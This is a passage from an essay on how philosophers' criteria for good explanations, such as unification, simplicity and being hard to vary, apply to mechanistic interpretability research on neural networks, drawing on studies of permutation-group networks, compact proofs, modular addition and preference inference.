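These formulas depart from the ordinary idea of unification. Suppose we run a network on all 256 combinations of eight binary inputs, and our explanation is that it computes either parity or the opposite of parity, with equal probability. Each output has a probability of ½, and so does the whole set of outputs. The co-explanation is −1 − (−256), or 255 bits. If we then learn that the network computes parity, every output has a probability of 1, and so does the whole set. Co-explanation falls to 0, the same score as a lookup table that lists the 256 outputs.

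The formula gives the same score to a rule that yields every output and a table that lists them, although only the rule unifies the outputs. It gives a much higher score to an explanation that leaves open which of two rules is right. Kitcher's account handles this case better because it considers how many conclusions we can derive from one stringent pattern.

The formula is useful because it measures how much we would learn from each observation about the others while their common cause is uncertain. It comes from Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo (2020), who point out that conspiracy theories are unusually co-explanatory because they link many unrelated events to one hidden cause. A high score is therefore a poor reason to accept an explanation unless the explanation is also simple.

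For Deutsch's criterion, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this function, so that no small edit to it gives a higher value. If k is the explanation's length in bits, hv is the two-part code length with a minus sign in front. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small edit would shorten the total description.

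A correct lookup table passes this test. If we change an entry, the table makes a wrong prediction. If we delete an entry, we save a bit but need another bit to state the missing output. But we could have filled in the table to fit any data, which is what Deutsch objects to. The myth of Persephone also passes if ties are allowed, because replacing her name with another of the same length would fit equally well. If ties aren't allowed, a good algorithm fails too, because we can rename its variables.

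The formula also does not match the reasoning behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that changing a hard-to-vary explanation should make it less successful on new data, but the formula uses only the data the explanation was fitted to. They have a separate formula for success on new data, which they call fruitfulness. The prediction by Gao and colleagues that their model would misjudge the nesting of long lists is a good example of fruitfulness, because they derived it from the circuit before they had observed the mistake.

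### Scores for four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods using a written rubric with three grades for each virtue, rather than calculating values from the formulas. One of the methods is clustering, which groups similar inputs or activations and treats a typical member of each group as a guide to the rest. Their main judgements are:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Makes testable predictions; researchers can choose the number of groups | Gives no causal steps; outliers may spoil its predictions on new data |
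| Sparse autoencoders | Accurate and fairly simple; one set of features serves many activations | Features can be ad hoc and easy to vary |
| Circuits | Make causal claims that interventions can test | Poor unification; few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Take account of precision, accuracy and simplicity | Nobody knows how to apply them to large models |

Sparse autoencoders do badly on Deutsch's criterion partly because some of their features help to reconstruct activations but barely affect the network's output. A researcher could change these features freely without changing what the explanation predicts about behaviour.

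Researchers often want a circuit to be complete as well as minimal. A circuit is complete if it responds like the full network when researchers remove the same parts from both, and minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For the network that copies its input to nodes A and B, only the circuit with both nodes is complete.

Circuits score poorly on unification because researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. An exception is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that language models reuse induction heads for many tasks. This kind of unification is a testable claim about the network, because removing a head that two tasks share should affect both.

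### Matrices or cosets

The inconsistent explanations that prompted the framework concern networks trained to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. Given two permutations, the network has to identify the single permutation that has the same effect as performing one after the other. The 120 permutations of five items form a group called S₅, in which any two permutations combine to make another and each has an inverse. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and there are only 14,400 possible input pairs.

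Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Such an assignment is a representation, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. On this account, the network works in three steps:

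1. It turns the input permutations a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its ReLU neurons multiply them to obtain ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on the matrix's main diagonal. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

The evidence included the discovery that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of a single irreducible representation.

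Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and type of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that move item 5 to place 1". Suppose a neuron tests whether two permutations together move item 5 to place 1. The permutation applied first moves item 5 to some place k, and the other moves whatever is in some place j to place 1, so together they pass the test if j equals k.

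The neuron can check this by addition. It assigns −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the first permutation as k goes from 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the other as j goes from 1 to 5. The sum is 0 exactly when j and k match. ReLU also turns negative sums into 0, so one neuron gives 0 for some mismatches too, but a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those. There are 25 tests, one for each combination of item and place, and their results identify the permutation.

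Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks trained on S₅. Deleting the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Reversing the sign of one permutation's values reduced accuracy to 0, while reversing the signs for both permutations left it at 100 per cent. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes each neuron a better test of whether the sum is 0, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

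"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" argued that its account fitted most of the evidence for matrix multiplication equally well. For example, the score of a candidate answer tracks the trace of the matrix product because the network in effect counts how many cosets the candidate shares with the right answer. The paper found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except for a one-by-one matrix that records whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps. It therefore agreed with "A Toy Model of Universality" about many patterns in the weights but disagreed about the steps that produced the answer.

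### The structure both teams missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each representation in these networks rearranges a small set of vectors. For the most common representation of S₅, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each permutation of five items rearranges the vectors in the same way as the items. This explains why neurons follow cosets, because the permutations that move a given vector to a given position form a coset.

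Their account also describes how the neurons work together. There is a neuron for each pair of vectors b and b′, and all the neurons in a circuit share a direction a. Given the permutations x and y, a neuron's activation is

ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′],

and it adds −b·ρ(z)b′ times this activation to the score of each candidate answer z. Each neuron therefore penalises candidates for which b·ρ(z)b′ is positive.

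We can rewrite the sum of these contributions so that x and y appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which shows how z differs from the right answer. When z is the right answer, this combination leaves every vector in place. The largest penalties would then come from pairs in which the two vectors are the same, but the ReLU outputs 0 for these pairs. The right answer therefore avoids the largest penalties, and Wu and colleagues prove that, for some representations, it always gets the highest score.

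The account also explained a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension. The more common one can act on a set of five vectors and so needs 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons. Across all the representations of S₅, networks learned those with smaller sets of vectors more often.

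New evidence did more than unification to settle the dispute. Wu and colleagues found the vectors by examining which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. For the weights that one neuron applies to one input, their description is logically equivalent to the two earlier observations taken together, so at that level it unifies them without predicting anything new. It also makes claims about how a neuron's input and output weights are related and how different neurons fit together, which researchers can check against the weights.

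Both earlier accounts were incomplete, so choosing the simpler one would not have given a researcher the full explanation. Wanting a unified explanation was more useful as a reason to keep looking, since each team had found a real pattern that the other had not fully explained.

The interventions had not settled which explanation was correct either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been following the coset account, and the results changed in the same direction. They conclude that, in this case, interventions could give strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it.

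### Explanations as compact proofs

Wu and colleagues then used their explanation to prove that a network is accurate. Jason Gross and others had developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that find the largest number in a list. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken the bound. A record of the verifier's run serves as the proof, so the proof's length is proportional to the running time.

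For the permutation networks, the verifier works as follows:

1. Construct an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score exceeds every other score in the ideal network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones in a way that would reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is greater than the possible difference.

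If the right answer leads by, say, 10 in the ideal network and the real network's errors can reduce this lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right. The explanation saves time because the ideal network treats all pairs of permutations symmetrically, so one run is enough to check the ideal network's accuracy. With m neurons and n permutations, this method takes time proportional to mn², compared with mn³ for testing every pair.

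Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Testing every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy, while the proofs based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4 per cent on average. The guarantee was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks but 0 for about half. The guarantee from the coset explanation was 0 for every network, because the possible differences between the ideal and real networks were always too large.

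Many of the failures had an identifiable cause. In some networks, the direction a varied between neurons when it should have been constant, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks fitted both earlier observations, about representations and cosets, so those observations alone would not have revealed that some networks worked differently.

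*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes grading an explanation's faithfulness by the tightness of a bound. This is reasonable when the bound also takes little compute to verify, because the verifier could save time only by using structure present in the weights. A weak bound is less informative. For example, the coset explanation describes real patterns, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a proof. Tight bounds are therefore better evidence for an explanation than weak bounds are against one. Wu and colleagues found the reverse for interventions.

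An explanation that gives a tight bound may still leave out some of the network's steps. We could prove that the wasteful XOR network copies its first input by showing that the second half of its steps undoes the first half, without working out any of the running values. The proof would have to include this cancellation, which the short account "copy the first input" omits, but it would still reveal little about the network's intermediate states. A researcher who wanted to verify those states could try to prove how the network responds to interventions.

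Scale is the main obstacle, because in larger models the parts that an explanation leaves out create many small errors with no obvious structure. A proof of the model's performance has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, which can make the bound useless. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests estimating typical errors instead, which would give up the guarantee.

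Later work has extended the method. Chun Hei Yip and others found that ReLU neurons in networks trained on modular addition approximate an integral, and used this to bound the networks' errors in linear time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite a forthcoming paper on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. This could make proofs easier, but the proofs would apply to the altered network, whose mechanism might differ from the original's.

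### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 11 + 3 = 2. It is one example of combining elements of a group. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a transformer that did modular addition by treating numbers as angles and rotating one by the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* then showed that this method was a special case of matrix multiplication. These results suggested a unified picture in which networks trained on different groups all learn versions of one algorithm.

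But Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues found a second algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two numbers' angles by multiplying quantities that depend on them. To add 2 and 4 on a 12-hour clock, it adds 60° and 120° to get 180°, which points to 6. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 90°, and doubling that angle also gives 180°.

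The midpoint method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. When two numbers are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, but the scores it gives to possible answers still depend on the distance between the two numbers, even when it always chooses the right one.

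Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or initial weights could determine which algorithm it learned. Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those that always gave both numbers equal attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Someone who found the clock algorithm in one network and, preferring a single explanation, assumed that the others used it too would have been wrong about some of them.

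The same mistake is possible even when the networks differ only in their initial weights. Only about half of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S₅ clearly fitted their explanation, and the two types of sorting network that Gatmiry and colleagues found could also come from the same training set-up. The fact that two networks perform the same task is therefore only weak evidence that they use the same mechanism. Before extending an explanation to another network, researchers need to test it there or compare the two networks' internal states, as Sun and Toneva did.

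### When virtues conflict

Kuhn did not think his five criteria could settle every choice, because scientists may interpret a criterion differently or disagree about which matters most. When Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun, his system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's and contradicted the accepted physics. Whether it was simpler depended on how simplicity was measured. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to explain in outline why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values, which influence scientists' choices but don't determine them.

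Samir Okasha drew a more radical conclusion in "Theory Choice and Social Choice" (2011), using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved about voting. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories, and asks for a rule that combines these rankings into one. The rule should meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every criterion ranks one theory above another, so does the overall ranking.
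- The overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides the overall order.

Arrow's theorem implies that no rule for choosing among three or more theories meets all four conditions. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to weigh the criteria, but if this argument is right, there are none.

Majority voting shows what can go wrong. Suppose three explanations of a network have these rankings:

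| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Explanation A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Each loses to another on two of the three virtues, so none is best overall.

Okasha suggested a solution based on Amartya Sen's work. Arrow's theorem applies when we know only the order in which each criterion ranks the theories. If we also know how much better one theory is than another, and can compare these amounts across criteria, acceptable rules exist. The two-part code makes accuracy and simplicity comparable by measuring both in bits. Compact proofs have no common unit, since the bound is a percentage and the other measure is time. Testing every input gives a better bound than assuming nothing but takes longer, so neither method beats the other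 on both measures.

Michael Morreau rejected Okasha's first condition on the grounds that a theory's simplicity is fixed, unlike a voter's preferences, so a rule does not need to handle every imaginable ranking by simplicity. This is a good reply if we have settled on a measure of simplicity. But for explanations of networks, the ranking can depend on the language the researcher chooses, as it did with the table and the formula for parity. A rule meant to work for any reasonable language would have to handle both rankings.

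Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues can conflict and let researchers weigh them according to their purposes. They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important. This is sensible advice for choosing a useful explanation, but two researchers with different purposes could prefer incompatible accounts of the same network, and we could not tell from their purposes which account described the network's steps correctly.

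### What virtues do in a particular dispute

People often argue that virtues can break ties because theories that have them are more likely to be true. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that even if this were correct, it would seldom settle a real dispute, because serious rivals all have virtues. In the dispute over permutation networks, for example, Chughtai and colleagues' account had wide scope, since it applied to many groups and included modular addition, while the coset account was fruitful, since it led to the successful experiment with the absolute value.

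Tulodziecki distinguishes between a theory having a virtue and that virtue having an epistemic role. On her view, a virtue has an epistemic role when it helps the theory meet the epistemic goals of science, which it can do even if it doesn't make the theory more likely to be true. Whether it does so depends on the rivals available at the time and the questions scientists are trying to answer, so we have to examine each case separately. Sometimes the virtues break a tie between theories, and sometimes the tie remains until new evidence arrives. For example, the dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves lasted for almost a century before an experiment decided it.

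Her view conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a virtue as a reliable sign of truth, but it describes their favoured method well. Wu and colleagues tried to write proofs that were shorter than testing every input, and failed for about half of their networks. The failures showed which networks they had not yet understood, but not how those networks worked. They then examined the weights of those networks and found the varying directions and missing pairs.

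## Whether simplicity is evidence for the true mechanism

A virtue such as simplicity can guide research without being a sign of truth, as it did when Wu and colleagues tried to shorten their proofs. Simplicity is evidence only if the simpler of two explanations is more likely to describe the mechanism in the network. Philosophers and statisticians have given several general reasons to trust simpler hypotheses, and the way networks learn may provide a more specific one.

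### General arguments for simpler hypotheses

The most direct argument that simplicity is evidence starts from a prior, the probabilities we give to hypotheses before seeing any data. Solomonoff induction gives each program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. If two programs fit the data equally well and one is g bits shorter, the shorter one is 2^g times as probable. It keeps this advantage however much data we collect, as long as both continue to fit equally well.

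Its conclusions are only as good as the prior. If bubble sort is 30 bits shorter than insertion sort, the prior makes bubble sort about a billion times more probable, and writing both programs in a different language could reverse those odds. A partial defence of the prior is that infinitely many programs have to share a total probability of 1, so only finitely many can have a probability above any given level, and extremely long programs must be improbable. But this holds for every prior, including one in which probability rises with length up to a million bits and falls only after that.

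*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) follows the physicist David MacKay in describing a preference for simplicity that needs no such prior. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many results, so it assigns less to the results we see. Suppose one explanation predicts that each of ten interventions will change a network's output, while another has ten switches that we can set to predict any pattern of changes. If all ten outputs change, the first explanation gave this result a probability of 1. The second, with every setting equally likely, gave it 1/1,024. But once we set the switches to match the result, the second explanation fits just as well. As in Rosenkrantz and Henderson's argument about families of equations, any advantage the first explanation still has comes from how we divided the prior probability among the settings.

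Another argument claims only that simpler hypotheses predict better. Suppose we fit curves to ten noisy measurements. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and misses most of the points slightly. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten and passes through every point, but it fits the noise as well as the trend, so it usually does worse on the next measurement. In the 1970s, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how to correct for this. His criterion scores a family of curves by

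log L − k,

where L is the likelihood of the family's best-fitting member and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The polynomial beats the line only if its log L is more than 8 higher. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that Akaike's result explains why scientists should care about simplicity even if they have no reason to think that the world is simple.

When two explanations fit equally well, the criterion favours the one with fewer parameters, but the reason for trusting the criterion may not apply here. A network normally responds the same way each time we repeat an intervention, so there is no noise to fit. Researchers can still overfit a mapping to a sample of inputs, as Sutter and colleagues found when they tested their mappings on unfamiliar names. But if both explanations fit every result in the stated set, the set contains no further results that the simpler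 one could predict better.

Philosophers asked in 2024 whether Akaike's criterion, or the similar Bayesian information criterion, could help choose between mechanistic explanations. They concluded that the criteria apply to some submodels of certain mechanistic models but are little help in comparing full ones. This seems right for networks. A researcher could use Akaike's criterion to choose between two curves that relate a neuron's activation to the strength of a feature. But the comparing and copying circuits for the same-or-different task differ in which nodes depend on which, and neither has adjustable numbers, so k is 0 for both.

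Learning theory can bound a network's prediction error using the length of the network's description rather than its number of parameters. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) proves such a bound for data generated by a short program, such as one that checks whether a number is prime. The bound applies to the network with the shortest description that fits all the data. In the prime example, if the n training examples are random numbers from 1 to N, this network's average error on new numbers is at most proportional to (ln N)/n. Always answering "not prime" has an error of about 1/ln N, so the network is much more accurate once n is much larger than (ln N)².

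The proof relies on the small number of short descriptions. At most 2^1,001 networks have descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer. A network that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most 0.99^n. With 70,000 examples, the probability that any network with both a description this short and an error rate this high fits them all is less than 1 in 10,000.

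The same calculation works for explanations. If an explanation takes 1,000 bits, including its mapping, and correctly predicts 70,000 randomly chosen interventions, it will almost certainly predict at least 99 per cent of the set they came from. This is a good reason to trust a short explanation's predictions about untried interventions. However, the calculation works in any language that we fix in advance, even one in which "grue" is a basic word, and it gives the same guarantee for every short explanation that fits. We therefore can't use it to choose between two of them.

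The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends simplicity as an efficient way to reach the truth. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many attention heads contribute to a behaviour, and each contributing head will eventually show up in some experiment. Three have shown up so far. If the researcher guesses four and no further head appears, they must eventually change their answer to three or never reach the truth. If a fourth head then appears, they must change back to four. Someone who had answered three until the fourth head appeared would have changed their mind only once. Kelly's argument doesn't establish how probable it is that there are only three heads. It also assumes that later experiments will settle the question, so it doesn't apply when two rival explanations fit every possible result.

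Sober came to think that parsimony has no general justification and can be justified only by facts about the subject being studied. When two species share a trait, for example, biologists often prefer the explanation that it arose once in a common ancestor. Parsimony is a good guide here only because new traits are rare. If such a trait arises in a lineage with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a single origin is a thousand times more probable than two separate ones, but if the probability is 0.9, a single origin has almost no advantage.

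Sober's view can apply even when rival explanations fit all the data, provided we know how often the relevant process produces each kind of mechanism. It also fits the results of Gatmiry and colleagues, whose sorting networks were mostly single-stage under one training set-up and all two-stage under another. Researchers who want to treat simplicity as evidence about networks therefore need to look at how those networks were trained.

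### Reasons to use an explanation and reasons to believe it

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not to believe it, because being easy to learn, apply and extend matters to a theory's users and has no bearing on whether it is true. On his view, accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. He also pointed out that a more informative theory cannot be more probable than a less informative one that it implies. For example, "the network sorts its list by insertion" explains more than "the network sorts its list", but it would also be false if the network sorted its list another way.

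In 1989 he added that the best explanation we have thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, accepts this argument and so concludes only that the best explanation is more likely than the rivals we have considered. The matrix and coset accounts of permutation networks were a bad lot of this kind, since both were incomplete.

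Elliott also rejects the idea that a more virtuous hypothesis would explain the evidence better if it were true. She considers someone who learns that some visible stars are millions of light years away. One hypothesis is that the universe is billions of years old and light travels at a constant speed. Another is that the universe is less than 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Elliott argues that each would explain the evidence equally well if it were true, although the first is far more plausible. Similarly, if a network really XORs its inputs twice, that long procedure explains its output as well as a short one would have. A defender of simplicity therefore needs a reason to think that simple explanations are more often true. Elliott does not reject the view that theoretical virtues can track the truth, but she does not try to defend it.

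A realist can reply that van Fraassen needs simplicity as well. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate means believing its predictions about observations nobody has made, and countless theories agree with every observation so far but disagree about the next one. If simplicity is a reason to expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue, it is hard to see why it would not also be a reason to believe a theory about things too small to observe.

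This reply shows only that van Fraassen has trouble doing without simplicity, not that simplicity is a reliable guide. The two sides also have less to disagree about in a neural network, because it has no unobservable parts. Anyone who believes an explanation is empirically adequate already believes that it correctly predicts the results of interventions researchers haven't tried. Van Fraassen's objection then applies when two descriptions predict the same result for every intervention and someone treats the shorter one as a discovery about the network.

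### Whether training favours simple functions

An argument based on training could supply the facts that Sober asks for. It needs three premises:

1. Training favours networks that compute simple functions.
2. A network that computes a simple function usually has a simple mechanism.
3. Researchers measure simplicity in a language that matches the bias of training.

If all three are true, the simplest explanation that fits a trained network is more likely than its rivals to describe the mechanism.

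The best evidence that training favours simple functions comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), which studied functions of seven binary inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten the string of its 128 outputs. A function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity K, roughly as 2^−K.

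If each function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the probability falls just fast enough to offset the growing number of complicated functions. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability fell only in proportion to 2^(−K/2), the network would be 2⁴⁰ times (about a trillion times) more likely to compute some function of complexity 100 than some function of complexity 20.

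Earlier researchers had also found a bias towards simple functions, but could not easily vary it to test its effect. Mingard and colleagues used neurons whose response follows an S-shaped curve, which let them weaken the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. With the widest range, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But there are so many complicated functions that the network nearly always computed one of them.

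They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. Networks with the strong bias made far fewer mistakes than networks with the weak bias when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated. Across 1,000 training runs for each of three functions, the strongly biased networks usually learned something simpler than the correct function, and the weakly biased ones something more complicated.

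The team also predicted the complexity of the functions the trained networks learned. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by a measure of how well functions at that level fit the training data, and the results closely matched the trained networks. Networks trained on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects showed similar patterns, and drawing their initial weights from a wider range made them less accurate. The team could not calculate the full prediction for networks of that size.

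This strongly supports the first premise for small networks, because the team changed the bias and saw the effect on learning. The support is weaker for language models, because Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training algorithm adds.

Their results are also about functions, not mechanisms. They grouped all weight settings that gave the same outputs, so a bias towards sorting would give no reason to expect bubble sort rather than insertion sort.

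Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models like neural networks, comes closer to mechanisms. The number of parameters is a poor guide to a network's complexity. In one experiment in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data. Singular learning theory instead measures how precisely the weights have to be set. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how the volume of suitable weights near a solution shrinks as we tolerate less additional error ε. Roughly,

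volume ∝ ε^λ.

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and the additional error is w². If we reduce the tolerated error by a factor of 10,000, the range of suitable weights shrinks by a factor of 100, so λ is ½. If the additional error is instead w⁴, the range shrinks by a factor of only 10, so λ is ¼ and we need fewer digits to specify the weight.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) connects this measure to description length by proving that neural networks have a two-part code whose extra length depends on λ. In Watanabe's theory, the main penalty for a solution's complexity is λ log₂ n bits for n training examples. With a million examples, reducing λ by 1 lowers the penalty by about 20 bits. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, which gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

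Two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms can have different values of λ. If training worked like an ideal Bayesian learner, it would increasingly favour the network with the lower λ, which would be a bias towards simple mechanisms in one sense of "simple". But ordinary training only approximates such a learner, and λ measures how precisely the weights must be set, not the length of an explanation. A mechanism with many parts whose weights can be imprecise could have a low λ and still need a long explanation.

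### Simple functions with complicated mechanisms

The network that XORs its inputs twice computes a very simple function in a needlessly long way, but somebody designed it that way. Evidence from networks that do arithmetic suggests that training can also produce complicated mechanisms for simple functions.

Addition has a short definition, and children learn a short procedure for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that a small set of neurons is important for simple arithmetic in language models, and that each neuron follows a rule of thumb. For instance, a neuron might be active when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and make the answers that match this pattern more likely. Together, these rules explained most of the models' accuracy and were already its main source early in training.

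*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reaches a similar conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model studied by its developer, Anthropic. The paper reports that the model adds using learned heuristics and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. A separate path estimates the size of the sum. To add 36 and 59, the model could combine an estimate that the sum lies between 88 and 97 with the fact that it ends in 5, which leaves only 95.

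If these accounts are right, the shortest description of the outputs does not describe the mechanism. A table of the last digit for all 100 pairs of digits takes about 332 bits, while "add the digits and drop the ten" takes far fewer in most languages. Someone who inferred that the mechanism is simple because addition is simple would then have chosen the wrong explanation.

Some models also seem to use two mechanisms at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin". In their account, one path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer.

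Here, which path looks simpler depends on how much the explanation has to cover. Suppose a model knows the states of 1,000 cities. A table from each city directly to one of 50 capitals takes about 5,644 bits. A table from cities to states takes the same number, and a second table from states to capitals takes another 282, so the two-step account is longer. But if the model can also give a second fact about the state, such as its governor, the direct account needs another 1,000 entries and the two-step account only another 50. The direct account then takes about 11,288 bits and the two-step account about 6,208. In either case, choosing only the shorter account would leave out something the model does.

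These findings are harder to interpret because researchers used sparse methods to obtain them. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, and transcoders can turn a computation into a lookup table that the original network doesn't contain. For addition, a sparsity penalty would favour a separate feature for each pair of final digits. A model that added numbers by rotating angles, as in the clock algorithm, might therefore look like a table of digits through such a transcoder. Nikankin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the model's own neurons, but they too kept only the most important ones and classified them by simple patterns.

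Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are a biased selection of successes. They treat their diagrams as hypotheses to test on the original model. Their interventions hold the activations in earlier layers at chosen values, so the direct effects in those layers are certain to agree with the diagram. They therefore put more weight on changes to the model's final answer. These changes support the intermediate step through Texas more strongly than they support any claim about how many separate features carry out an addition.

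Other evidence suggests that mechanisms become more unified as models grow. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and opposites were active each time, and the model then translated the result into the language of the question. Larger models shared more of this circuitry across languages. A single mechanism for many languages is simpler than a separate one for each, so some simple regularities in language seem to have simple mechanisms. The second premise may therefore hold for some abilities and fail for others within the same model.

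### Goals, planning errors and the language of simplicity

The last premise, that our measure of simplicity matches the bias of training, faces a problem that researchers first noticed when studying how an AI system could work out what people want from what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes. A woman who says she wants more exercise but always takes the lift may want exercise and lack willpower, or she may want to take the lift and be good at getting what she wants.

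Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The result is a policy π, which gives the action that the person takes in every situation:

p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. Knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation is therefore not enough to deduce what the person wants.

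A preference for simplicity might seem to help, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it doesn't rule out some absurd explanations. Three of them fit any policy:

- The person values everything equally, and the planner produces π whatever the reward function.
- The person values exactly the actions in π, and the planner always chooses the most valued action.
- The person hates exactly the actions in π, and the planner always chooses the most hated action.

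In the proof, we calculate π from any explanation that fits by applying its planner to its reward function. A few extra instructions are then enough to build each of the three absurd explanations from π. If the simplest explanation takes a million bits and those instructions take 50, none of the absurd explanations takes more than 1,000,050 bits. This assumes a language in which the instructions are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result fails in some contrived languages.

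Reversing both parts of an explanation causes a further problem. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

We could explain a person's behavior by assuming that they want the opposite of what they seem to want and also plan in the opposite way, and this explanation would be about as simple as the reasonable one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that a reasonable explanation has to specify many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and with the order of the questions. They conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that go beyond simplicity and that people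 could not have learned from observation alone.

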